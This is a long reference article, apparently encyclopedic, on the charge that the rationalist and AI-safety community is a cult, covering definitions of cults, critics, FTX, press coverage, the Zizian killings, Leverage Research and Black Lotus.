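# The claim that the rationalist and AI-safety community is a cult

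## What the charge says and whom it is about

The rationalist community is a movement of people who want to reason better and act on what they conclude. It formed around a few blogs in the late 2000s, has its social centre in the San Francisco Bay Area, and took up the dangers of artificial intelligence long before most people had heard of the subject. Critics have called it a cult for most of its existence, and many now say the same of people who work on AI safety. These critics differ in what they mean by the word and whom they apply it to.

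### The community and its neighbours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who argues that superhuman machines would kill everyone, founded the forum LessWrong in February 2009. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog on which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing since 2006. The community's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of Yudkowsky's essays on how to think. They draw on probability theory, especially Bayes' theorem (the rule for how far new evidence should shift a belief), and on the psychology of common mental errors. LessWrong's stated purpose is to improve human reasoning and decision-making. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 660,000-word serial in which Harry applies the scientific method to the wizarding world. A quarter of the 1,636 readers who answered a 2013 survey had found LessWrong through it.

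Three nonprofits in Berkeley run much of the community's organised activity. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped create, researches AI safety. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, split off from MIRI in 2012 and teaches reasoning techniques; it held about 60 workshops between then and early 2020. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a sister site for technical work) and Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former hotel. According to *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025), people meet at Lighthaven every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences, and each December hundreds of rationalists mark the winter solstice with songs and speeches about the fate of the world.

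Many Bay Area rationalists also live together. Brennan writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that the first of their group houses, Benton House, was meant to recruit talented young rationalists. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with ties to various groups around the community. People from groups that turned out well, such as Benton House, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing calibration games (exercises in judging how sure to be). Someone living this way may find work, friends, romance and housing all in the same circle.

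A reader of LessWrong does not have to live this way. Of 558 users who answered a survey in 2023, almost half lived in the United States and most of the rest lived in western Europe or Canada. The community has no membership list, and some people who clearly belong to it prefer to call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". Anyone who alleges that people are being controlled therefore has to specify which people.

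Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, shares many people with the rationalists. The two also shared a major donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. His crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. But the two groups only partly overlap. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 22% of 3,060 respondents called themselves effective altruists. In surveys of effective altruists, the share who had first heard of EA through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to 8% in 2020.

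Rationalism has deeply influenced AI safety, but the two communities only partly overlap. The New York Times lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the people influenced by rationalist philosophy. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, told the newspaper that gatherings like MATS, a training programme that meets at Lighthaven each summer, matter more than academia as a way into the field. Yet many people who work on AI safety in company laboratories, universities and government institutes have no tie to LessWrong. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists to warn of catastrophe, came to the subject after decades of academic work on neural networks. Nobody seems to know how many people belong to both communities.

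Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, makes the broadest version of the charge, that the cult is the centre of the field and everyone else in the field is "in effect, a smokescreen". As evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, Gyges notes that he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Both points are correct, but they are odd evidence for a cult, because Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop racing towards superhuman AI and they have carried on.

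### Three claims that share a word

People who say "cult" here are usually making one of three claims:

1. **The community as a whole is a cult.** The Alignment Forum's own wiki records that critics have said this of LessWrong many times, with Yudkowsky as the leader.
2. **The community is not a cult, but it produces them.** Brennan's essay is the main statement of this view.
3. **Belief in AI catastrophe is a doomsday religion.** This is a claim about an idea and the people who hold it, wherever they live and whatever they read.

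To show that the whole community is a cult, a critic needs evidence about the lives of ordinary members, such as who tells them what to do, whom they may see, and what happens when they disagree or leave. Much of what critics offer is about something else. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, cited the billions at stake and the lives the group has transformed, and asked The New York Times "how much more cult-y does it have to be". Money and reach show power over the outside world, not over members. Epstein also said that cultish religions get people to neglect present problems for a fantastical future. That is closer to the evidence needed, but a person can have strange priorities without anyone controlling them.

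Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, including the Zizians (outsiders' name for a loose group that reporters link to six deaths), but calls the community overall "remarkably functional". Whether this supports the claim that the community produces cults depends on how many people the community has, how often similar groups form in comparable subcultures, and whether rationalist ideas or habits helped cause these ones. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways.

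People who agree on little else describe the community as a doomsday religion. In April 2026, on the day that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). The philosopher Émile P. Torres, whom the same article profiles, applies the term "secular religion" to a much broader group. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of futurist beliefs that runs from transhumanism (the aim of outgrowing the limits of the human body) through rationalism and effective altruism to longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority). Torres finds in these beliefs a promise of immortality, a paradise in space, a last judgment and, in the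 freezing of the dead, a resurrection. Torres also includes those who want to race ahead with AI, which would make Andreessen's quarrel with the doomsayers a dispute within the same religion.

Critics have objected to both framings. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that polemic is in the eye of the beholder. Brennan thinks it dishonest to group Andreessen, who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, with people who expect it to kill everyone or make them immortal. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD told Metz that the religious angle of his New York Times article was editorial comment and didn't belong in a news story.

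Parallels with religion are easy to find but don't establish much. It would be more informative to know whether believers revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, whether they tolerate doubters, and whether outsiders reach similar conclusions independently. Even that wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, which has to be assessed separately. It also matters which belief is being criticized. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and many people work on AI safety without expecting doom.

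Critics often slide from one claim to another. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, ties salvation stories and abusive experiments in the community's past to the question of whether the public should trust its alumni on AI. That history is a fair reason to discount someone's bare word, but not an argument that other people can check. A killing by members of a breakaway group is also very weak evidence about how a programmer in a Berkeley group house lives, and whether the community is healthy doesn't settle whether it is right about AI.

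The claims may be connected in one way. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups went wrong chiefly because of what they believed, and that isolation and manipulation made it worse. If they are right, believing that the world is about to end may help turn a small group into a cult. But this is a hypothesis about what caused the problems in a few groups, and the existence of the belief does not confirm it.

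### What "cult" means to those who study such groups

The word "cult" comes from the Latin *cultus*, meaning worship or veneration, and historians still write of the cult of the Virgin Mary without intending an insult. Harvey, in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, traces the hostile sense to nineteenth-century Protestants, who used it of Mormons, Spiritualists and other groups they thought heretical. This sense spread in the 1960s, when young people in the West began joining new movements and their families became alarmed. By the 1980s academics were divided between "cultic studies" and the study of "new religious movements". Those in cultic studies, many of them psychologists and counsellors, relied on the testimony of former members and warned of brainwashing. Scholars of new religious movements, many of them sociologists, pointed out that people left these groups in large numbers, apparently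 of their own accord, and objected to "deprogrammers" who kidnapped members to change their minds.

This produced no agreed definition. Rosedale and Langone (2015), who between them led the International Cultic Studies Association, quote two. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defines a cult as a group with an ideology that binds its members through their ties to a charismatic leader and expects their total commitment. Such a group is at high risk of becoming abusive but may not yet be so. The definition by the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West and Langone includes abuse. They describe a group that shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing, and uses unethical techniques of persuasion and control to advance its leaders' goals, to the actual or possible detriment of members, families or the community. It may be a business or a therapy group as well as a church. Rosedale and Langone concede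 that cults lie on a continuum with a large grey area, that no scientific test settles whether a group is one, and that their association keeps no official list. They would rather families asked which practices a group has and how those practices affect people.

Many scholars of religion would stop using the word "cult". They argue that using it judges a group before anyone has examined it, denies members' agency, and can help justify state violence; Harvey gives the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidian compound at Waco as an example. In *The C-Word*, Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) recommend asking what a speaker means by it, such as strange beliefs, a controlling environment, a duplicitous leader, or bad politics. They accept that the word is useful when it helps survivors of abuse describe what happened to them. That exception matters here because some of the people who use the word about rationalist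 groups are former members. From here on, "cult" means a group that controls and harms its members through devotion to a leader or a doctrine, which is close to West and Langone's definition.

"High-demand group" is the usual polite substitute for "cult". It means a group that asks for much of its members' time, loyalty and private life, whether or not those demands do harm. A monastery would qualify, and probably a start-up in its first year. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces the term to a 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing, which used "high demand" to sort sociological data. By 1979 anti-cult campaigners had adopted it as a more persuasive way of saying "cult", and Laycock argues that it now makes the old prejudice sound like expertise. That warning is fair, but the term is still useful as long as "high-demand" and "harmful" stay separate findings, each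 with its own evidence.

### Lifton's checklist, and five questions

Most later checklists descend from Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, studied the "thought reform" by which Chinese Communists set out to remake people's minds, and drew from it eight features of what he called a totalist environment:

- *Milieu control*: the group governs what members see, hear, read and say, and eventually what they can admit to themselves.
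- *Mystical manipulation*: those in charge stage experiences that seem spontaneous, in the name of a purpose that overrides ordinary decency.
- *The demand for purity*: everything is either wholly good or wholly evil, and since nobody can meet the standard, everybody is guilty.
- *The cult of confession*: members must expose their private thoughts, and sometimes own up to things they never did.
- *Sacred science*: the doctrine is beyond question and also supposedly scientific, so a critic is both wicked and irrational.
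- *Loading the language*: stock phrases bring thought to a stop.
- *Doctrine over person*: when experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience has to give way.
- *The dispensing of existence*: the group decides who has a right to exist and who does not.

Lifton warned against superficial comparisons. No environment is completely totalist, and many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. Every group has some loaded language, for instance, so rationalists' heavy jargon is by itself weak evidence that they are a cult.

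The list also omits a charismatic leader and exploitation, both of which Lifton gives weight to in his later writing on cults. He was describing the methods of a party when he drew up the list. The five questions below combine its eight features with the definitions above. The grouping is this reference's own, and neither Lifton nor anyone else has validated it.

1. How much authority does a living leader have? This comes from Zablocki's definition more than from Lifton.
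2. How far does the group control daily life and outside contacts? Milieu control belongs here, and so do manipulation and forced confession.
3. How does the group treat dissent? Sacred science, loaded language and doctrine over person all bear on it.
4. What does leaving cost? In Lifton's extreme case a person who strays may lose the right to exist. Milder costs are a job, a home and all of one's friends.
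5. Does the group exploit or harm its members? The guilt that the demand for purity creates counts, as do lost money, overwork and sexual abuse.

None of the five questions is about whether a group's beliefs are odd or true, so they cannot settle the dispute about doomsday religion. They apply to groups of people, and the answers may differ sharply between one group house and another, between a nonprofit's staff and its workshop guests, or within the same organisation between 2017 and 2026.

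## Who has made the charge, and how it spread

Some of the first people to call LessWrong a cult were regular readers who liked much of it. The best documented is David Gerard, a systems administrator and longtime Wikipedia volunteer. He also edited RationalWiki, a site that sceptics founded in 2007 to rebut pseudoscience, mostly by making fun of it. Gerard started RationalWiki's article on LessWrong soon after LessWrong opened, and *Reliable Sources* (TracingWoodgrains, 2024) quotes the early text. He called most of the essays very interesting and Yudkowsky smart and thought-provoking under "the good", but listed "the personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky" under "the bad".

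By March 2021, RationalWiki's *LessWrong* had softened this charge. It said that the appearance of a cult "has faded", though the like-mindedness behind the criticism had not, and it praised members for changing their minds when they met a good argument. But the article also described how a critic had asked how to end a long quarrel with LessWrong members. Yudkowsky suggested putting a notice on every post of the critic's blog, regretting the page and calling Yudkowsky "a decent and honest person". This somewhat resembles Lifton's forced confession, although Yudkowsky offered only a fresh start in return.

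### Roko's basilisk and "phyg"

In July 2010 Roko, a leading contributor to LessWrong, posted an argument about a future AI that is friendly to humanity. More than 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI would want to have existed sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had understood this and still not given all they could to research toward building it. A punishment normally can't change the past, but Yudkowsky had developed a decision theory on which you should choose as if you were also settling what any accurate prediction or simulation of you will do. If people can foresee the AI's threat, and the AI can work out how they would respond, the threat might have an effect before the AI exists. It could only influence people who had thought of it, so reading the post supposedly put the reader in danger. The argument was therefore named "Roko's basilisk", after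 the mythical creature that kills whoever looks at it.

Yudkowsky replied with insults, deleted the post and its comments four hours later, and banned the subject for five years. He later said that the argument fails because a friendly AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment once it existed, and because the blackmail would require people to know things about the future AI that they don't know. He said he banned the subject because some readers had reported nightmares and because some other version of the argument might work. Roko later agreed that the post should not be public, and wrote that he wished he had never learned of these ideas.

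Outsiders were understandably reminded of a cult, because people were losing sleep over a hell for those who failed to donate to Yudkowsky's own institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute), and Yudkowsky had forbidden anyone to discuss it. But a leader who wanted to profit from that fear would have left the post up. The ban shows that Yudkowsky could close a subject on his own forum, as most forum owners can, but it is weaker evidence of what members believed. Gwern, a well-known writer on the site, said that only a few of them took the basilisk very seriously.

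Gerard did much to make the episode famous. While he was still a LessWrong regular, he predicted that it would be "in every history of the site forever", and from early 2013 he returned to RationalWiki's article on it hundreds of times. Slate magazine ran a long piece on the basilisk in July 2014. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard began editing Wikipedia's page about LessWrong two days later, just after another editor had added a section on the basilisk.

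Members of LessWrong were meanwhile worrying about the word "cult". In a 2012 post, *cult impressions of less wrongsi* (SI was the Singularity Institute), a user pointed out that Google was suggesting "cult" to people who typed the site's name. The user thought nobody was seriously arguing the charge, but asked newcomers whether the site had struck them as cultish and what might help. Some members began writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter shifted thirteen places, so that search engines would not associate the site with the word. According to LessWrong's *Phyg*, people discussed cults there partly because they wondered whether they had joined one, since "there sure was a charismatic leader" and enthusiasts said the site had changed their lives.

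One member objected that "phyg", a private code word for managing the group's image, was just what you would expect of a cult. Another replied that most people and organisations care what strangers think of them. The reply seems right. Members used "phyg" to keep arguing about whether the group was a cult, whereas what Lifton called "loaded language" stops people from thinking.

### SneerClub

Around 2015, contributors to a Reddit forum that mocked bad philosophy started a separate forum to mock rationalists, because posts about them were taking up too much of the first. They named it after a comment in which Yudkowsky described a "Sneer Club" as a gathering of bullies who enjoy picking on designated targets. According to LessWrong's *Sneer Club*, they displayed the comment in the forum's sidebar.

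Most of their arguments have little to do with cults. In the *r/SneerClub archives*, one member warns a newcomer off charities that try to prevent human extinction. The member argues that nobody can measure such risks, so the probabilities are made up, and people who try to maximise the expected good will decide where to send money based on invented numbers. The same member thought dangerous AI so remote that it should be left to science-fiction writers, a view that now looks wrong. In another thread, former readers complain that Yudkowsky relabelled ordinary psychology in his own jargon, and that writers in his circle build long, careful essays on a false premise, such as that some races are smarter than others.

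People in that thread speak of "the Yudkowsky cult", but mostly as shorthand. One member, who had met the community through a rationalist girlfriend, mentions its "general cult-like behavior" without giving an example, then says the bigger problem was political. Several still admire rationalists' stated goals.

The forum has since moved to awful.systems, a site independent of Reddit. Gerard posts there under his own name and links to his articles on Pivot to AI, a news site about the failings of AI. In September 2025 he shared a New Humanist article called "The rationalist murders", but most of his posts that month were about AI products that don't work. Members also do their own research. In 2026 CinnasVerses went through tax filings to ask who really owns Lighthaven and who lent the money for it. These are fair questions to ask a charity, but they concern its finances rather than whether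 it controls people.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and frequent target of SneerClub, wrote in *De-sneering my life* that its members come across as "angry, depressed, pathetic". Yet he himself kept his distance from rationalists for years, he says in *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now*, partly because they gave off "some (not all) of the vibes of a cult", with Yudkowsky as the guru. He had in mind the parables and the teaching that a select few must bear the burden of steering the future.

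### FTX and effective altruism

Soon after FTX collapsed in November 2022, Gerard wrote that EA was "three or four movements in a trenchcoat", some of which did good work while others were "rationalist AI cultists". He called effective altruists "desperately sincere" and urged them to get rid of the cultists. So at this stage he was applying the word to one wing of EA.

Gerard made a longer case in *Ineffective altruism* in February 2023. He argued that rationalists had more or less taken over EA, because they did much of the organising and the other wings could not get rid of them. The surveys mentioned earlier suggest that rationalists have not taken over the membership, but a small group can still run a movement's institutions. Gerard added that, according to Yudkowsky's followers, "you must give them all the money you have". This line is satire, and EA's best-known pledge asks for a tenth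 of one's income.

Gerard's main evidence of cult-like conduct was a report in Time magazine in which women described sexual harassment and abuse in the movement, and he cited it when he wrote of "frankly cult-like abuses inside EA". The report is evidence of harm, the fifth of the questions above. But sexual abuse also happens in universities, companies and churches, and Gerard does not say what made this abuse cult-like. A better argument would be that the victims found it hard to complain or to leave. Reporting on the Bay Area scene, quoted by the newsletter writer Max Read, gives some evidence of that. Women who reported abuse there said that others branded them as trouble and shut them out while protecting the men, in a circle that overlapped heavily with the AI industry. If that is right, a woman who complained could lose both her friends and her job prospects.

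Gerard ends by quoting a stranger's remark that anyone who devotes their life to bringing 10^54 simulated minds into being is "in a cult". This repeats the claim about doomsday religion and is not evidence of how EA treats its members.

He describes FTX's relationship with EA as affinity fraud, in which a con man gains people's trust by being one of them, and he counts ordinary effective altruists among the victims. Many of their programmes suddenly lost their funding.

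The FTX affair does show poor judgement at the top of EA. In 2018, when Bankman-Fried had only his trading firm, Alameda, the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism (one of the movement's main organisations) reviewed allegations that he was doing business unethically and took no action. In 2021 an effective altruist remarked that the movement's funding depended heavily on Facebook and FTX. Leaders seem to have given a rich man who shared their values more benefit of the doubt than they would have given a stranger. Professional investors, who had their own money at stake, made a similar mistake.

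None of this shows that anyone controlled EA's members. People whose salaries depend on one donor have a reason to keep quiet about him, but that is true at any charity with a large benefactor. Affinity fraud can happen in any group whose members trust one another, whether or not it is a cult. Many effective altruists admired Bankman-Fried as a donor, but they did not treat his word as doctrine. They also did not support him after his downfall. Gerard reports that most were horrified, and that members of the EA Forum investigated his political donations, which had gone largely to candidates friendly to crypto.

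The closest thing to control in the story is the treatment of staff at his company. In *Weird Internet Communities*, dubsartur relays an effective altruist's account of staff who moved abroad, worked long hours and were encouraged to date one another. The post is anonymous and summarizes somebody else's essay, so it is little more than a reason to look further. Even if the account is accurate, it describes only the employees of one firm.

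### The case against Gerard

TracingWoodgrains set out to show that Gerard was pursuing a grudge. Between 2010 and 2014 Gerard posted more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong, most of them earnest and friendly, and remarked early on that he had expected the site to be weirder. He then soured on it, disliking the talk of race and IQ, the libertarian assumptions, and some users' willingness to hear out neoreactionaries (a far-right movement that wants to replace democracy with something like monarchy). By early 2014 he found much of LessWrong "utterly offputting and repellent".

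TracingWoodgrains argues that from that year Gerard used Wikipedia to tie LessWrong to the basilisk and to neoreaction. He helped a friend research and publicise a book that discussed Yudkowsky alongside neoreactionary writers, then cited another acquaintance's essay about the book as a source on the link. He removed a survey he had added himself, in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong users called themselves neoreactionaries. He also boasted of sending "SO MUCH material" to Cade Metz of The New York Times for an article on the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Gerard was then the most active editor of Wikipedia's page about Alexander, and in 2021 other editors voted to ban him from the subject.

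TracingWoodgrains admits to being a "close onlooker" with "strong opinions" and many rationalist friends. Gerard declined to comment, saying he could not see it as a productive use of his time. One reader of the article thought it understated how often rationalists and neoreactionaries now mix in person.

Even if TracingWoodgrains is right on every point, the article shows circular sourcing about neoreaction, not that the cult charge spread in the same way. A grudge also doesn't make a charge false. Someone with a grudge will tend to leave out whatever helps the other side, as Gerard did with the survey, so it would be unwise to rely on his selection of facts. But the women's accounts in Time, the trustees' review in 2018 and the deletion of Roko's post don't depend on his word. People who leave a group angry are also often the outsiders who know it best. A critic's motive matters most when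 there is no other witness, and in that case it makes sense to look for one.

### The general press

Most newspaper readers first encountered the charge in early 2025, when reporters connected a fatal shootout in Vermont to the circle around Ziz LaSota. On 31 January Read published a long explainer that makes the second of the three claims. Read says that rationalism doesn't by itself lead to violence but has been "a breeding ground" for groups that are at best cult-like. According to Read, LessWrong invites people who want to improve themselves, change their minds when they lose an argument, and follow valid reasoning to weird conclusions. Read thinks each trait is good, but that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants company, is "endlessly persuadable by sophistry", and has lost the useful habit of rejecting an argument because it sounds crazy.

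This is plausible, and it fits the view of several of Brennan's interviewees that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult. But Read takes the traits from LessWrong's own description of who would enjoy the site, which would also fit many graduate students. Read also cites other groups, and admits to lacking the patience to fully investigate a dispute about one of them.

Shorter accounts were less careful about which group they were calling a cult. SFGate, a San Francisco news site, had written of a "Bay Area death cult". In *Words from an ex-Zizian-adjacent person*, jmason (2025) repeated the story, describing a "Mansonesque death cult emerging from" the rationalist and EA community. That August, in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, Leslie (2025) called rationalism an admirable project in many ways, but argued that people who push too hard on rationality end up in fantasy.

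The best-known version of the first claim, that the whole community is a cult, is Greg Epstein's remark to The New York Times the same month. Epstein had watched rationalist and EA groups grow at Harvard for a decade, so he was speaking partly from his own observation. He asked how much more "cult-y" the group would have to be to count as a cult and answered "Not much", which strictly means that it falls slightly short of being one.

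Few others repeated that reservation. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* called the conference campus a "compound", a word that many Americans will associate with Waco. The headline of SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) treated the same Times article as good publicity. By March 2026, Wikipedia's *Rationalist community* quoted Epstein next to a sentence saying that some current and former members find aspects of the community cult-like.

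In September 2026 the charge became an argument about who should influence AI policy. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a public post warning that AI might kill everyone, which drew more than 100 million views within a day. Duncan published his essay on the community's history eight days later, and the Chinese technology site Huxiu carried a translation, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), two days after that. Huxiu ended its summary with a criticism that doesn't depend on the cult charge. It said that the people who assess AI and those whose work they assess belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, and it called for declared interests, independent replication and outside oversight. Gyges, writing in October, opened with a picture of Yudkowsky meeting Senator Bernie Sanders, under the line "These people shouldn't make policy."

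Other coverage that autumn returned to the killings. Cathell's (2026) Washington Examiner article, *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, is about the Zizians alone. Calling them a cult doesn't amount to any of the three claims, because it leaves open how the wider community is connected to them. But a reader who sees only the headline could easily take "AI doomsday" to be the cult's name. Cathell also writes that the group has "one shared mission", stopping AI, whereas in Read's account LaSota's writing is at least as much about animal rights and a theory that each half of the brain is a separate person.

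*Zizians* (Kay, 2026), published in the magazine Quillette in November, reviews a book on the group by the journalist Andy Ngo. The magazine's summary counts eight deaths, while most reports count six, and says that LaSota turned AI doom and Roko's basilisk into a cult. LaSota did write that she came to believe unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. In Roko's version, the AI would punish people who had not done enough to help, but LaSota expected to be punished for trying to save the world.

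## The groups that went wrong, and whether there are unusually many

Critics who say the community produces cults mostly have three groups in mind: the Zizians, an organisation called Leverage Research, and a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus. All three grew up around the Bay Area community in the 2010s. Only the Zizians are linked to killings, and as of early December 2026 no court has convicted anyone of them.

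### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota trained as a computer engineer and moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Rents were high, so she and some friends lived on boats, including an old tugboat they sailed down from Alaska. She went to CFAR events, where she talked about her theory that the two halves of a brain can have different values and genders, and that either half can be good or evil. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her behavior at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota.

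LaSota had meanwhile turned against CFAR and MIRI. She and her friends accused them of misusing donors' money, discriminating against trans women and ignoring the welfare of animals. In November 2019 LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others protested at a CFAR event in Sonoma County. LaSota and Borhanian wore robes and masks. A group of children was staying at the same site. After a 911 call, the police wrongly believed the protesters were armed, arrived in force and arrested all four. The protesters accused CFAR's staff of making a false report and sued the county over their treatment, but a court dismissed the suit.

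Afterward, a rationalist anonymously published a warning calling the group a cult and naming it the "Zizians", so the charge against this group came from inside the community years before newspapers reported it. An anonymous rationalist also blamed a 2018 suicide on the group's practice of trying to sleep with half the brain at a time. LaSota replied that the person had not done it correctly. Reporters do not include this death in their count of six.

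The first of the six deaths was Borhanian's. By 2022 several of the group were living in trailers and trucks in Vallejo, north of San Francisco, on land belonging to Curtis Lind, who was suing them for unpaid rent. Lind said that in November a group of them attacked him, stabbed him about fifty times and left a sword through his body. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder under California's felony murder rule, which can hold people responsible for a death that results from their crime. Prosecutors have also charged one of the two, Leatham, over Lind's injuries, which cost him an eye, and over an alleged escape attempt, according to Briefly's *'Zizian' suspect to face charges in escape attempt from Solano County jail*. The trial is due to start in January 2027.

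Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on 31 December 2022. In June 2026, prosecutors charged the couple's daughter Michelle, an associate of LaSota's, with murder, burglary and conspiracy. The district attorney said Michelle did not act alone and may not have fired the gun (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Michelle denies any involvement, and has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

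On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death outside his property in Vallejo. He was due to be an important witness in the case about the 2022 attack. Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder, a data scientist, with the murder and allege that he meant to stop Lind from testifying.

Three days later David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, stopped a car in northern Vermont. Maland and one of the car's occupants, Ophelia Bauckholt, were killed in the gunfight that followed. The driver, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty to murder, and federal prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer said he had been waiting 18 months for the government's evidence, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). The defence has also questioned whether the officers' accounts of the shooting are accurate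 and candid. The judge held the first hearing in over a year on 28 September and set another for 23 November, according to Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026). Michelle Zajko is charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland.

Four of the six dead were outsiders: Lind, Maland and the two Zajkos. The other two were associates of the group. Borhanian died in the confrontation with Lind, and Bauckholt died in the one with Maland.

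LaSota herself faces no murder charge. In January 2023, five months after she faked her drowning, Pennsylvania police found her at a hotel while looking for the weapon used on the Zajkos. They charged her with disorderly conduct and obstructing the investigation, and she stopped appearing in court that December. Maryland police arrested her, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025 after a landowner complained about people parked on his property. ABC News reports that all three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She has pleaded not guilty to that charge.

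In March 2026 the federal judge ordered a review of whether LaSota was fit to stand trial. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will now represent herself. A judge would not normally allow this if the review had found her unfit. The only known conviction in the affair came in 2026, when one of the four protesters pleaded no contest to misdemeanours over the 2019 protest.

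The Zizians are less clearly a cult, in the sense used here, than the headlines suggest. LaSota's lawyers deny that they are one, and the people concerned don't regard themselves as members of anything. There are signs of control. Bauckholt and Youngblut both cut off their friends before the shooting, and a CFAR employee said that LaSota sought out vulnerable, isolated trans women. But Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, he may be better described as someone radicalised by her writing than as a member of a group that controlled him.

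### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage Research set out to find a complete theory of the human mind. According to Brennan, who gives the fullest recent account, its staff started from "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. They drew charts of one another's minds to fix whatever was wrong. They also practised "belief reporting", in which you resolve to tell the truth and then say what you "really" believe. Someone who had noticed only a passing irritation with their partner might report not loving them, and break up with them.

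This work on people's minds was called debugging, and a session could last six to ten hours. One trainer who broke people down in these sessions couldn't sleep because her own sessions had given her panic attacks.

When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers at Leverage tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and similar cues, and they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor. Over time, many of them concluded that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around someone's beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

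Researchers at Leverage lived together and mostly dated and socialised within the group. Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail, and stepped in when debugging caused a mental health crisis. Some people were helpless when they left. By the questions in the first section, this is strong evidence of control over daily life and of a high cost of leaving. It is weaker evidence of a dominating leader, because the former members whom Brennan interviewed insisted that no single person was to blame. Some research groups stayed fairly normal to the end.

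Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage employee, had published a long account in October 2021. Curzi described hours-long sessions in which colleagues tried to remove demons that they thought a rival faction had planted in them, and psychological symptoms that lasted well after the organisation broke up in 2019. Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage, responded by publicly expressing regret for what Curzi had been through. Leverage then held an inquiry, which reported that a few people had had very bad experiences but most had not. This finding fits what Brennan heard about the differences between research groups, though an organisation's inquiry into itself deserves some suspicion. Curzi's essay and Brennan's interviews also both mention demons and hours-long sessions, but the interviewees had had four years to read the essay and may have been influenced by it.

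Black Lotus, by contrast, revolved around Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. Dill ran the camp and built a system of ideas partly out of a roleplaying game, *Mage: The Ascension*. The system was meant to help people get past social norms and take charge of their own lives. Dill supposedly understood it best, which gave him a lot of power over everyone else. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men act mostly to get sex and women to get resources for their children. If an outsider was popular, he would find or invent a way that person exploited others.

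One former member thought this cynicism did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to trust people again. When someone objected to his behaviour, Dill would ask several followers about it. If three told him he was wrong and the fourth took his side, he sent the fourth to talk to the person who had complained. Another member had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and he discovered that he could manage a dozen people. Black Lotus fits the definition of a cult better than Leverage does, because it had a leader and a doctrine and it harmed members.

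### Brennan's explanation

Brennan's article is the most careful attempt to explain why this keeps happening. Besides the ten interviews, it draws on conversations with people who knew the community's early days. Brennan discloses that the interviewees include exes and former clients. An outsider would probably have learned much less, but ten people within one insider's reach are not a representative sample. Most of the evidence also comes from groups that went wrong, so it is hard to tell what they had in common with groups that didn't.

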